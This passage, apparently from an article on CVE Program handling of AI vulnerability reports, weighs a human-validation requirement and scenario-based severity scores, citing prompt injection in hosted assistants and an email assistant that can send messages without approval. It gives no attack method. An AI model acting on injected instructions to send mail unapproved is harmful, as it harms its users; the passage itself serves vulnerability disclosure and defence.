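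The requirement for human validation would probably have stopped the SQLite batch, but MITRE accepted those reports through its public form, which the pilot doesn't cover. Extending the requirement to everyone could exclude valid reports, because a volunteer who finds a prompt injection in a hosted assistant may be unable to reproduce it after the vendor changes the model.

The pilot's advice on writing records would be easier to adopt. The CVE Program recommends describing the configurations and permissions an attack depends on, and suggests that a CNA could use a field in the CVE record that ties a severity score to a scenario. The email assistant's maker could use that field to publish a score of 2.1 for customers who connect only newsletters and 7.4 for those who connect a mailbox and let the assistant send messages without approval.
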